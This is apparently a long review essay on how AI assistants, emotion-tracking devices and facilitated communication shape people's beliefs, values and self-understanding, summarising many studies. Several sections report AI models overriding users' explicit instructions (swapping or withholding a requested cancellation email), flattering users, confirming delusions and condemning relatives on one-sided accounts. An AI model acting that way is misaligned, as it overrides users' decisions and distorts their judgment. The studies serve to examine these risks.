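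People notice descriptions that feel wrong. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, showed 18 regular ChatGPT users a total of 215 inferences that a program had drawn from their own chats. The users reacted with more curiosity than distress, and much of their discomfort came from feeling misrepresented. That discomfort gives little protection against a description that is wrong but pleasant.

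### Rating oneself after talking to a chatbot

An AI might also influence how people see their own personality without describing it. In *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) had 92 Americans rate themselves on 20 traits from 0 to 100, chat with GPT-4o for 5 to 15 minutes, and rate themselves again. Half discussed personal topics, such as what they would do if money were no object, and the others discussed topics such as why cats are popular on the internet. GPT-4o rated itself on the same traits.

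After personal conversations, people's self-ratings moved closer to GPT-4o's, with the average gap narrowing from about 21 points per trait to 19. After impersonal conversations, the gap narrowed by less than a point, which could have been chance. Both effects are small compared with the ordinary variation in such ratings. People's answers changed by almost 8 points per trait between the two questionnaires, mostly in directions that canceled out. Of those who discussed personal topics, 72% said they had noticed no change in how they saw themselves, which is unsurprising for a shift of about two points.

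Li and colleagues interpret the result as people taking on the chatbot's traits, much as friends come to see themselves as more alike. A simpler possibility is that a friendly chat made people feel a little better about themselves. Most of the traits were positive, and a model trained to be agreeable would probably rate itself highly on them, so anyone who felt better would have moved toward GPT-4o's ratings, whatever its personality. Repeating the experiment with chatbots that have different personalities would test this.

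Talking with an AI can also briefly shift people's values. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), 200 American adults advised people facing three real dilemmas and filled in a questionnaire about their own values each time. Some discussed the second dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which were told to support their reasoning without recommending anything or promoting any value. The others read a fixed, AI-written list of considerations. People who had chatted then gave more weight to personal goals, such as achievement, relative to social ones. The difference was 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, but it had almost disappeared by the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI.

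There is little evidence so far of longer-lasting effects. *Tailored to you* (2026) compared personalized and ordinary chatbots over five sessions and found no difference in users' general self-efficacy, their confidence that they can cope with what comes up. Li and colleagues also regard the shifts they measured as short-term, but suspect that the effects of repeated conversations could add up.

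### Devices that report feelings

Experimenters have been giving people false information about their feelings for sixty years. In 1966 the psychologist Stuart Valins showed men photographs of women while playing recorded sounds that he told them were their own heartbeats. The sounds changed speed at certain pictures, and the men later rated those pictures as more attractive. Valins suspected that they had searched the pictures for something to explain their apparent reaction.

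In 2018 Victoria Hollis and colleagues told some people that a skin sensor measured stress and others that it measured engagement. People's judgments of their own emotions shifted to fit the label. Some overrode their own judgment because they believed that the system had privileged information about how they felt.

*Dice in the Black Box* (2018) describes an "E-meter" that was presented as showing people's emotions as they wrote but moved at random. Many users tested it by watching how it responded to each word, yet they rated it as slightly accurate. They tended to dismiss contrary evidence, such as the meter falling when they wrote something happy. Three users wrote as if it could detect their real mood even when their words didn't show it.

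Readings from real devices carry some information, and people don't always defer to them. In *The Data-Expectation Gap* (2025), a study of smartwatches, users trusted themselves when they were sure how they felt. But readings that suggested a worse state sometimes worried them, and better readings cheered some of them up. A few felt that a positive reading invalidated their bad mood. *Emotionally Aware Moderation* (2025) reports that four users of an emotion-tracking dashboard said it didn't match what they felt.

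People can also learn from such a label. *Speejis* (2025) tested a tool that adds visual emotion cues to voice messages. When two participants disputed its results, the researchers asked them to demonstrate what they had meant and played the recording back. The participants were surprised to find that the label fitted how they sounded. The speaker or a friend can check a label for tone of voice by listening, but a smartwatch wearer can check a stress score only against how they feel, which the score may already have changed.

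Models can still misjudge people's feelings when given larger records of their behavior. In *Seeing Is Not Knowing*, Ding, Zelazny and colleagues (2026) gave ten language models the private Instagram messages of 80 adolescents with a history of depression or suicidal thoughts or behavior, about 2.4 million messages in all, and asked the models to predict each adolescent's answers to eight questionnaires. The models were better at predicting experiences that leave visible traces, such as discrimination and bad treatment by peers, than whether the adolescents felt supported. They often predicted that adolescents who received kind messages felt supported, even when the questionnaire showed otherwise. Their predictions could also be numerically close to the true scores without identifying who was struggling more, as can happen with a generic profile.

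### Who decides what a feeling means

Inoshita (2026) argues in *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?* that the person who has an emotion has the final say on what it means, and that better measurement cannot change this. Suppose several people label the emotion in the message "Fine, do what you want", and some choose annoyance, others resignation and others sadness. Three labelers are too few to show how opinion divides in general. A thousand would show this more precisely, but if opinion really is divided, they still wouldn't agree.

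Inoshita defines the meaning of an emotion as this distribution of labels and calls the remaining disagreement among labelers irreducible. Researchers cannot realistically recruit enough labelers to estimate the distribution reliably for a single message, even when an emotion-reading program reports high confidence in one label. Inoshita adds the moral premise that nobody should treat a system's output as the authoritative answer about something the system cannot recover. Since the person also knows the context, she keeps the authority to interpret the emotion.

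The argument has a gap, because the distribution of strangers' labels describes how an expression looks to other people, and the person having the emotion couldn't predict that distribution either. The statistics therefore weaken the program's authority about what she feels without establishing her own. Her authority has to come from her knowledge of the context, which sometimes fails to provide it, as with Moran's patient, who knew only from evidence that she was angry at her dead parent.

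The conclusion is easier to defend as a rule about who decides than as a claim about who is right. Kim, whose earlier proposal Inoshita builds on, would design emotion-reading systems around such a rule, so that the user remains the final judge even when the system predicts well. An assistant could then tell Ruth that her last few messages to a client sound angry. But if she replied that she had only been in a hurry, it could not store "Ruth is angry with this client" in its memory. If she is fooling herself, she stays mistaken for a while, whereas a false entry in the assistant's memory could influence every later answer it gives her.

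### Defending answers one never gave

People can also lose authority over their own views without noticing if a record seems to show what they think. In 2005 the psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two photographed faces they found more attractive. They then used a card trick to hand each person the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Most people missed the switch and explained a choice they had not made, sometimes citing features that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this choice blindness.

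People can also mistake altered political opinions for their own. During a Swedish election campaign, the same group secretly altered voters' answers to a survey so that their overall score put them in the opposite camp. The voters detected no more than 22% of the altered answers, and 92% of them accepted the overall score. In a 2018 study, Thomas Strandberg and colleagues found that people's attitudes could still be shifted toward the altered answers a week later. The shift was larger when people had given reasons for the answer they believed was theirs.

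The voters in these experiments believed they were looking at their own answers, but an assistant that writes "what you mean is" is openly offering an interpretation, and the reader can object to it. The employees in Shang and colleagues' study often did object when they could see which score was the program's. The choice blindness findings therefore apply better to products that present an inference as a record, such as meeting notes or a stored list of the user's opinions.

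Suppose Ruth only complained of being tired, but an assistant later tells her, "You said in March that you wanted fewer clients." She would probably take this as a report of her words and might start explaining why she wants fewer clients. Strandberg's result suggests that explaining would strengthen the new opinion. Researchers could test this by having an assistant slightly misstate what users had said, presenting the misstatement as a guess to some users and as a record to others, and comparing their opinions a week later.

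### Goals that people have not formed yet

Even an assistant that reports people's words perfectly may have to guess what they want. A woman might ask an assistant to write invitations to a family party. She doesn't care about the font, so any choice will do. She knows the address but forgot to give it, so the assistant can ask. But she hasn't decided whether to invite her estranged brother, so there is no decision for the assistant to infer.

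In *How Systems Treat Intent*, Ram, Kumaran and colleagues (2026) reviewed 198 papers on interactive AI systems and found that the systems almost never distinguish tentative preferences from firm commitments. They draw this distinction from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who observed that people commit to plans before they have settled every detail.

Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that assistants routinely act on goals that their users are still forming. They call these cases "Fantasia interactions", after the Disney film in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to carry water, falls asleep, and wakes to a flood. They blame both users, who ask for finished products because working out what help they need takes effort, and developers, who train assistants to respond with complete, polished answers.

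In one of their examples, a person asks how to be more productive without realizing they are burned out. A list of productivity tips would be *premature execution*, because it answers a request the person might have changed after more thought. If the tips feel helpful that evening but leave the person worse off in a month, the result is *false satisfaction*. If the person then considers only other ways of getting more done, the first answer has caused *anchoring*.

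As a remedy, Jo and colleagues propose that an assistant identify the kind of task, estimate how far the user's thinking has progressed, and choose its help accordingly. Someone with only a vague idea for an essay would get questions or possible angles, while someone with a full outline would get a draft. The interface would show the estimated stage and let the user go back. When unsure, the assistant would decide whether to answer or ask another question by trying to minimize

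E[M] + λC

where E[M] is the expected harm from an unsuitable answer, C is the cost of asking, such as the user's impatience, and λ is how much weight the developer gives to that cost. A developer who sets λ high will get an assistant that seldom asks.

Jo and colleagues tried two existing systems trained to collaborate or ask questions. One still produced polished text too early, and the other asked generic questions that delayed useful help. The researchers' own proposal, which nobody has yet tested, depends on detecting whether someone has made up her mind, and that may be as hard as guessing what she wants. They point out that a student who needs to learn the method and an engineer who needs only the answer can type the same math problem.

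The failures are also difficult to measure. Jo and colleagues propose measuring anchoring by how closely the user's final text resembles the assistant's early suggestions, but the two would also be similar if the suggestions were good. They acknowledge that questioning users risks being paternalistic, since many people want a quick answer and would resent the questions.

### A letter that changed the decision

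An assistant can also override a decision someone has already made. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) studied this in an experiment with 360 American adults. In a fictional scenario, the participants had invested $10,000 in a startup and worked with an AI assistant on a letter recommending it to other investors. Then the lead investor withdrew $6,000. All the participants chose to withdraw completely, signed a statement explaining why, and told the assistant to write a cancellation letter. Yang randomly assigned each participant to receive one of six scripted responses from the assistant.

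| What the assistant did | Sent any letter | Sent a cancellation letter | Later said they wanted a suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the cancellation letter | 88.3% | 88.3% | 43.3% |
| Wrote a letter suspending the investment instead | 86.7% | 11.7% | 70.0% |
| Asked whether they wanted its opinion first | 60.7% | 60.7% | 57.4% |
| Openly objected, citing their earlier reasons | 59.6% | 59.6% | 59.6% |
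| Reopened the decision without citing those reasons | 55.0% | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| Reopened the decision by citing their main reason | 46.8% | 46.8% | 64.5% |

The substituted letter appeared in full, but nothing marked the change. Of the 60 people who received it, 45 sent it. They were no more likely than people with an obedient assistant to feel that the assistant had questioned their decision or tried to change their mind. Open objections stopped many people from sending anything, but every letter they sent followed their instruction.

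Afterward, 34 of those 45 said they wanted a suspension, and 11 still said they wanted to cancel. But 26 of the 60 people (43%) whose assistant simply obeyed also said they wanted a suspension, and at least 19 of them had just sent a cancellation letter, so the 34 can't all be counted as cases of choice blindness. Many participants were evidently undecided, or cared little about a fictional investment. The fair comparison is between 43% and 70%, which suggests that the substituted letter changed the stated intention of about one person in four. Yang asked about intentions only after the letter had gone out, so the experiment can't show whether people missed the change, agreed with it, or adjusted their intention to fit what they had sent.

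Real models make such substitutions too, at least in constructed scenarios. Yang had six models discuss a planned stock market listing with a simulated founder, who then decided to keep the company private and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of the 90 responses did what the founder asked. In 36, the email announced a pause or delay instead, and in 45, the model withheld the email.

### When people misjudge what they want

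Always taking people at their word has drawbacks too, because they are often wrong about what they want and why. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair on the far right. None of the shoppers gave its position as the reason. People also misjudge how they will feel. In research by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues, academics overestimated how unhappy they would be years after failing to get a permanent post.

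Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, tested whether people make similar errors about what they want from an assistant. They showed 50 people pairs of email scenarios and asked which reply they would rather have AI draft. People ranked urgency as the most important consideration, but it had no overall relationship with their choices. The effort of writing the reply mattered most. Predictions based on what people said was important were right 57.7% of the time, compared with 61.3% for predictions based on how they had chosen.

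Lai and colleagues overstate this finding when they call it a complete inversion of preferences. Participants ranked effort almost as high as urgency, with average ranks of 2.18 and 2.06 out of 4, and the difference in accuracy was about one extra correct guess in 28. They were also wrong about why they chose an email, not about which one they wanted help with.

Results from the ASPECT study also hint that self-descriptions can mislead. The employees ranked AI-written replies to workplace situations without knowing how the researchers had produced them. Replies based on the program's profile of the employee came first 42.5% of the time, generic replies 32.5%, and replies based on the employee's own self-ratings 25%. However, the program had an advantage, because its replies also drew on excerpts from the employee's real messages.

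An assistant with records of someone's behavior may therefore predict some of her choices better than she can. But past behavior includes habits she would like to break. If Ruth usually says yes to new work, an assistant that predicts she will accept the next job will probably be right, but drafting her acceptance would make the habit easier to continue. The assistant could instead use the same records to point out that she accepted both of her late jobs without checking her calendar, and leave the reply to her.

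## Evidence from real conversations with assistants

Yang's participants were deciding about an imaginary investment, and most people in the other experiments also knew that researchers were studying them. Records of ordinary conversations show what people ask when they have their own reasons for asking. But these records have no comparison group, and each one ends when the user leaves the conversation.

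In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1,499,397 conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. (A different Sharma led the team that tested reframing on Mental Health America's website.) Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They looked for what they call situational disempowerment, which happens when an assistant makes a person's beliefs less accurate, or makes her value judgments or actions less true to her own values. This differs from the test for harm used here, because someone who carefully weighs an assistant's false claim and accepts it has been disempowered by their definition, even though she used her own judgment.

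### Potential and visible distortion

The researchers could seldom tell from a transcript what the user valued, so they mostly measured the *potential* for distortion. They compare this to the position of a doctor, who has great potential to mislead because doctors control a patient's treatment and much of what the patient understands about their own health, though most doctors don't mislead their patients. The researchers rated the potential as severe if, for example, Claude confirmed a delusion or the user handed over one decision after another. They counted distortion as actual only if the user gave some sign of it in the same conversation, such as acting on a false belief or regretting a message.

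To protect privacy, Claude models read the conversations. A small model discarded those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, leaving 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each kind of potential as none, mild, moderate or severe, and checked the moderate and severe cases for visible distortion.

Severe potential for distorted beliefs was more common than severe potential for any other kind of distortion. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 of these every day. This estimate applies Claude's rate to other companies' chatbots, whose users may want different things. About 40% of the Claude conversations were about software development, and less than 1% of those had moderate or severe potential for any kind of distortion. About 8% of conversations about relationships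 and lifestyle did. A chatbot that people use mainly for companionship could therefore have a much higher overall rate.

Visible distortion was rarer. The model found distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, distorted actions in 0.018%, and no distorted value judgments.

These rates are rough. To check the ratings, one person labeled 50 conversations on seven scales, and Opus 4.5 chose the same level 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. That agreement is fair, but 50 conversations are too few to show how often the model raises false alarms, which matters when real cases are so rare. If it wrongly gave a severe rating for beliefs to one in 200 of the conversations that passed the screening, about 550 of the roughly 1,140 severe ratings would be mistakes. In a separate test, the screening also wrongly discarded about 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe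 potential.

The researchers tested the checks for visible distortion even less. They adjusted the instructions until the results agreed with their own judgment on a handful of examples. They found no examples to test against for value judgments, so the absence of detected cases is weak evidence of how often such distortion occurs. Claude was also judging Claude, and a model may fail to detect the kind of flattery it tends to produce.

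### Verdicts on partners, relatives and oneself

The rating instructions separate facts about a person from judgments of her worth. If Claude confidently tells a user "This is burnout", that counts as a possible distortion of belief, because it could be false. Telling her that she is selfish counts under value judgments, but merely agreeing with a value judgment she has already made doesn't count. So if a user wrote that only a selfish person delivers late, and Claude agreed, the conversation could go uncounted, though the agreement might harm her as much as a judgment Claude made first.

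Claude usually confirmed what users already suspected or gave confident answers to questions that the available information couldn't answer. It seldom invented the false beliefs itself. The most common subject was what another person thought or felt, but users' own identities and abilities also came up often. The model summarized groups of similar conversations, using illustrative phrases instead of exact quotations. In one group, users said they were prophets, divine beings or chosen ones. Claude answered with words like "CONFIRMED", and users built more elaborate identities on each confirmation.

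Other users asked Claude to judge their family members. Claude called spouses and parents "narcissistic", "toxic" or "abusive" after hearing only one side of the story, and some users cut off relatives or planned separations as a result. Such a judgment also changes the user's story about herself, since someone who thought she was in a difficult marriage may come to see herself as a victim of abuse. This resembles narrative deference, except that Claude never witnessed the marriage.

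Such a verdict can be right, and Fricker's examples show how much a person can gain from learning the name for what has happened to her. Neither the researchers nor their classifier could identify which marriages were abusive, so some of the flagged conversations may have helped people leave dangerous homes.

It is still worrying that when users added context that favored their spouse or said they had mixed feelings, Claude typically treated this as a sign that they were playing down abuse. People who are being abused do sometimes play it down, but if Claude interprets every doubt this way, users can't use what they know about their own marriage to correct it when it is wrong.

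### Messages that people later disowned

In some conversations, users came back 50 or 100 times for complete romantic messages. Claude supplied the wording, the emojis and the timing, such as a wait of three or four hours before replying. Users often sent the messages with little or no change, then asked what to say next.

In one group of about 50 cases, users sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached to romantic interests, relatives or former partners, and then regretted it. The summary gives their reactions as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". These cases are the closest the records come to showing people disown something after learning what it was worth to them, but they concern what users said to others rather than what they believed about themselves.

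Many of these messages led to arguments, rejection or blocking, which would make people regret a message even if they had written it alone. Someone whose scripted apology won her partner back has less reason to return and complain that it didn't sound like her. The count may therefore include messages that people would have defended if they had worked, and it misses messages that worked but didn't express what the sender felt.

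Most people who adopted false beliefs expressed no regret. Some ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and still held those beliefs when the conversation ended. Since many were already suspicious before the conversation, the transcripts can't show how much they would have believed without Claude.

### Flattery and being in the right

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments on how people judge whether they were in the right in a conflict. They first measured sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or flattery, by comparing 11 language models with human advisers, and found that the models endorsed people's actions 49% more often. They also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had decided that all of these posters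 were in the wrong, but the models sided with the posters 51% of the time on average.

In the most realistic experiment, 800 Americans recalled a real conflict and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers randomly gave each person a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their actions as justified or as unjustified. In the two other experiments, people imagined being in a conflict taken from Reddit and read a single reply. The table shows how much answers differed, on seven-point scales, between people who got the flattering version and those who got the disapproving one.

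| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | -1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labeled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | -1.03 |
| Their own past conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | -0.49 |

Like Ruth, people in the live chat were judging their own conduct. They were randomly assigned a version of the assistant, so the one-point gap in how right they felt came from the assistant and not from what they had done.

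The effect was smaller for people's own conflicts than for imagined ones, as one would expect if knowing the facts protects people. But the experiments differed in other ways too. The researchers had picked imagined conflicts in which readers thought the person was wrong, whereas the real conflicts were ambiguous.

None of the experiments had a neutral assistant, so the gap could come from flattery that raised people's opinion of themselves, from criticism that lowered it, or from both. Cheng and colleagues explain that people often took neutral replies as approval. Nobody knew who had been right in the real conflicts, so some of the people who became surer of themselves may have been correct. Participants answered straight after one conversation, and the effect may have faded by the next day.

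People trusted a reply labeled as AI less than one labeled as human, but it influenced their judgment just as much. A friendly tone made no difference to their judgment either. Flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, so they may have influenced people partly by leaving it out, as one-sided completions can.

### Why people approve

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion were more likely to get a thumbs up than the average conversation. This was true for distortion of beliefs, value judgments and actions. It was also true across subject areas, so people giving more thumbs down when code fails to run doesn't fully explain it.

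One explanation is that approval reflects how a conversation felt at the time, which is a poor guide to whether it left people's judgment intact. Conversations with visibly distorted beliefs also had above-average approval, while those with visibly distorted actions had much lower approval. People may object once they notice the damage, and a false belief is harder to notice than a message that backfired. However, part of this difference comes from the method, because the model identified distorted actions largely from signs of regret, and someone who has just blamed Claude for a message that backfired is likely to press thumbs down.

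Alternatively, people may have "a robust human desire to defer", a possibility that Sharma and colleagues take seriously. When Claude acted as a moral judge, nearly all users had asked for its verdict, and some said they trusted it more than themselves. Deferring can be as reasonable as trusting a doctor. A man worn out by a dispute with his landlord may want somebody else to decide what to write, and may still be glad a year later that he asked.

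Cheng and colleagues' live chat study helps to separate the two explanations. Both versions of GPT-4o took a firm position on who was right, so people who only wanted to hand over the judgment could have done so with either. Yet those who got the flattering version rated its replies about 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Even if a desire to defer can explain why people ask for a verdict, it doesn't explain why they prefer one that favors them.

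Many participants also called the flattering version "objective" or "fair". People who had the disapproving version described it this way about as often, according to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, although both versions were slanted. So people probably do want to defer at times, but they can't easily tell whether the judgment they are deferring to is fair. Their approval is therefore no better a guide than the approval of the writers who preferred AI paragraphs that misrepresented them.

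Developers train assistants to give replies that people rate highly, often using a preference model, which predicts which of several replies people would like best. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models on 360 invented conversations designed to elicit replies that take over the user's judgment. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 replies made little difference to how often this happened, which suggests that the preference model neither encouraged nor discouraged the behavior in Claude.

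In the rated conversations, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, including within personal subjects such as relationships. The researchers can't say why. Newer models may have behaved differently, or users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. The mix of people who leave ratings may also have changed.

### What users say about it

The study's classifiers looked only for risks, so it doesn't establish Anthropic's claim, in its own account of the research, that AI's influence on personal matters is helpful in the vast majority of cases. A conversation rated "none" for risk might have helped someone a great deal or not at all.

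Users themselves describe benefits. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026) analyzed 5,370 posts from 11 Reddit forums about AI companions, mental health, religion and related subjects. People who post there aren't typical of all users, and the researchers paraphrased the posts to protect their authors. The posts are still useful because some describe changes in how people understand themselves, which the conversation records rarely show.

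One person had felt emotionally numb and had used films and other media as an escape. Talking to a chatbot helped them open up, work through past problems and become more aware of their feelings. Another compared the conversations to talking with a version of oneself, and said the conversations built "self-understanding and self-empathy". Someone who saw a therapist only every month or two used AI between sessions when they needed to talk right away. Several people found it easier to be honest with a program that couldn't judge them or get tired of them. Osler also allows that a chatbot might help a lonely person feel recognized.

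Someone who had adopted a chatbot's mistaken account of their feelings might report the same benefits, so posts that include some criticism of the chatbot are the most convincing. The person who had felt numb warned others not to let an algorithm become their "yes man". Another had spent so much time chatting that it affected their work. They realized that the chatbot mostly reflected what they put into it, so they told it to hold them to their own limits, and then found it easier to stop.

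Others were less sure that they were in control. A Christian who asked ChatGPT for guidance when prayers seemed to go unanswered was worried by how much it helped. Another user used ChatGPT to look for contradictions in several religions and felt that it had confirmed their conclusions about Islam. Other users objected that ChatGPT had ignored the context of the passages.

One user who turned to chatbots when lonely said that they helped in the moment, but that it was "almost like they're quietly shaping how I process things". Sharma and colleagues could easily have missed this kind of influence because they examined each conversation separately and couldn't follow users from one to the next or into the rest of their lives. If a chatbot gently suggests the same way of looking at things every night for a year, each transcript may show only a sympathetic reply.

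## Cases of people who rely on help to express themselves

Most people who ask a chatbot to write a text message could write one themselves, but some disabled people cannot speak, and they type so slowly or with such difficulty that they need help to say anything complicated. In facilitated communication, a helper supports a disabled person's hand at a keyboard, and controlled tests have repeatedly found that the helper chooses the words. With communication devices and brain implants, by contrast, the user starts each message, and a language model turns a few typed words or a noisy brain signal into sentences. Studies of both kinds of help mainly examine who chose the words and seldom measure opinions or self-understanding.

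### Different pictures for the helper and the child

The teacher Rosemary Crossley devised facilitated communication to help people with autism, cerebral palsy and similar conditions express themselves. A facilitator holds the person's hand, wrist or arm while the person points to letters. People who had never said a word seemed able to type sentences and even long reports.

Researchers can find out whether the facilitator or the person being helped is writing by giving them different information. *Authorship in Facilitated Communication* (Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi, 2014) reports tests of all 11 children who used the method at two schools in a Finnish city. The children had used it for one to three years, and school staff considered six of them to have normal or superior intelligence based on their typing. When a researcher asked one boy why he didn't use the method with everyone,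 his typed answer ended, "I want to be sure that I will be understood right."

When the helper knew the correct answer, the pair typed it 81 times out of 100, but when the helper did not know it, only 3 of 190 answers were even partly right. Many of the wrong answers matched what the helper had seen. In one task, the children saw a car, a train, a cup and a glass, while the helpers saw other scenes, such as a man standing at a bus stop. One pair typed "bus, person stands at the bus stop". In another task, a child saw a sleeping rabbit and the helper saw only the word "sleeps". The pair typed that a girl was asleep in bed and it was night.

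The researcher also asked the children to type their names while the helpers kept their eyes closed, and none succeeded. She then turned the paper keyboard face down. Two children turned it back over, but the other pairs went on tapping the blank side.

The method even hid some children's abilities. One girl could by herself write "Teddy eats honey" about a picture, but typed nonsense about it with a helper. Four of the children sometimes resisted the helper by force, or by spitting and kicking.

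The children were harmed because their parents and teachers responded to opinions and wishes that were not the children's own, while what the children actually believed may not have changed.

### How helpers can write without knowing it

Most facilitators seem to have been sincere. In *Clever Hands*, Wegner, Fuller and Sparrow (2003) ran five experiments to explain how people could type whole messages and believe that someone else had written them.

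In the first, 64 students were told to answer yes-or-no questions at random. Some questions were very easy, such as whether a triangle has three sides. Random answers would be right about half the time, but the students got 82% of the easy questions right because they could not keep their knowledge out of their answers.

In the third experiment, 19 students each rested two fingers on keys marked "yes" and "no", and a second person laid two fingers on top of theirs. The students had to sense which key this person wanted to press. The second person was secretly working for the researchers and heard no questions. The students still got 87% of the easy questions right. On average they gave their partner 36% of the credit for the answers, and none of them gave the correct figure of zero.

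In the fourth experiment, students first watched a film that either promoted facilitated communication or debunked it. Those who saw the favorable film gave their partner 41% of the credit for the answers, compared with 24% among those who saw the critical film. But the film made no difference to how many easy questions the students got right. A helper who doubts the method may therefore give the other person less credit but still supply the answers herself.

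Pressing one of two keys is much simpler than typing a sentence, and these students had no experience as facilitators. But typing a sentence involves many small choices, and Wegner and colleagues report that some real facilitators supply completions, typing the first letters of a word to get the person started or finishing a phrase once they understand the gist. They mistake their own words for the other person's, whereas participants in Zindulka and colleagues' memory experiment claimed a chatbot's ideas as their own. In both cases, people's sincere reports are poor evidence of authorship.

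### The professional verdict and its critics

In May 2026, the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities readopted *Facilitated Communication and Rapid Prompting Method*, its statement against these techniques. The association warns that such techniques can take away people's voices and keep them from learning methods that work. The statement lists eight other national organizations that reject facilitated communication or its newer variants, including the American Academy of Pediatrics and the American Psychological Association, and one that supports them, the Autism National Committee.

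In newer variants, such as the "rapid prompting method" and "spelling to communicate", the helper usually holds up a letterboard and doesn't touch the speller. The National Autism Center (2026) describes them as long-discredited approaches that have reappeared under new names, but there is less evidence on them than that suggests. The Transmitter's *Still no proof for facilitated spelling methods* reports on a review that found 5,856 publications mentioning these methods, but no adequate test of who writes the messages. One small study tested this and found no sign of authentic communication, but the researchers withdrew it before publication because a participant's mother revoked her consent.

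These methods have political support in the United States. *MAHA's Treatments for Autism* (Allen, 2026) reports that in April a federal advisory panel, which includes two people who spell with assistance, called for the government to pay for training in assisted spelling.

Defenders' strongest evidence is *Eye-tracking reveals agency in assisted autistic communication* (Jaswal, Wayne and Golino, 2020). Nine autistic young adults wore eye-tracking glasses while they answered questions on a letterboard that an assistant held. They pointed to about one letter a second, and 94% of the letters were correct. On average, they looked at 71% of the correct letters before pointing to them, typically about half a second ahead. Jaswal and colleagues argue that nobody could follow subtle cues to 26 different letters so quickly and accurately.

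This makes it unlikely that the assistant was simply moving the board under a passive finger. It also suggests that the participants knew something about English spelling, since they were faster with common pairs of letters. But the assistant had read the article aloud and knew the questions, so the study cannot separate her knowledge from theirs. The participants also paused before starting a new word, which Jaswal and colleagues take as a sign of planning. But a speller might also pause to wait for a hint about the next word, then spell the rest of it from memory.

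Jaswal and colleagues object to tests in which only the speller sees the picture. Children who talk get years of practice at telling adults things the adults don't know, while nonspeaking children get almost none, and an unfamiliar test may make them anxious. These are good reasons not to conclude much from one person's failure, but they don't explain the Finnish results well. A speech therapist the children knew ran those tests much like ordinary sessions, and the same children usually "succeeded" when the helper knew the answer. Anxiety might explain why a child typed nonsense, but not why she would type a word that only her helper had seen.

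The Autistic Self Advocacy Network objects for a different reason. It argues that professional bodies should assess what works for each person and consult nonspeaking people before adopting policies that could take away their means of communication. Individual assessment is a reasonable demand, and it could include a test of authorship. David Amaral, a psychiatry professor who thinks these methods may help some autistic people, told The Transmitter that such tests are a "very reasonable strategy" if enough people take part to show for whom the methods work.

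### Three words, several sentences

Augmentative and alternative communication (AAC) ranges from picture boards to devices that speak what a user types. *I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 2025) gives typical rates of 12 to 18 words a minute for AAC users, compared with 125 to 185 for speech. *It's Complicated* (Frisch, Wade and colleagues, 2026) reports that people who type with their eyes or a single switch may manage only about two words a minute.

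Language models can save much of this typing. *Adapting Large Language Models for Character-based Augmentative and Alternative Communication* (2025) describes KWickChat, which generates full sentences for the user to choose from, based on a few keywords, facts about the user, and what the other person just said.

Suppose that Daniel, an invented patient who types two words a minute, enters "doctor tomorrow no". He could mean any of these:

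- "I don't want to see the doctor tomorrow."
- "There's no doctor here tomorrow."
- "No, the doctor is coming tomorrow, not today."

In the first option, Daniel refuses an appointment, while the others are only about the schedule. If a nurse has just asked whether he wants an appointment, he most likely means the first. But if the device did not pick up her question, it has to rely on what people usually mean by such words. It might also offer three polite versions of the same refusal, which would let him choose the tone of his reply but not its meaning.

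Typing the first sentence in full would take Daniel four minutes. The keywords take a minute and a half, and reading the options and choosing one might take another half minute. If none is right, he has to type the whole sentence after all. Let *k* be the time for the keywords, *c* the time for choosing, *T* the time for typing the sentence and *p* the chance that the right sentence is among the options. Expansion saves time on average if

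k + c + (1 − p)T < T, or p > (k + c)/T

For Daniel, this means the device has to offer the right sentence more than half the time. He would do even better if he could spend another half minute adding one word, such as "want", to get new options.

The calculation assumes that Daniel rejects every wrong sentence. An office worker who types 40 words a minute can replace a bad suggestion of this length in 12 seconds, but Daniel would need four minutes. So he has a much stronger reason to accept a sentence that is nearly right. Frisch and colleagues expect users to accept longer predictions as they tire, and suggest that devices could offer more of them then. That would save effort, but it would also increase the model's influence at the times when users are least able to correct it. As a safeguard, the researchers also suggest reducing the language model's influence when the device detects that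 the user is making many corrections.

### Three months with a model of oneself

*I, Robot?* gives the most detailed account of everyday use. Its lead author, Tobias Weinberg, has relied on AAC for more than a decade and usually types on his phone and shows people the screen. For seven months he saved the messages he typed in face-to-face conversations, 19,764 in total. He and his colleagues used most of them to train a version of GPT-4.1 mini to finish his sentences, and he then used the model for three months.

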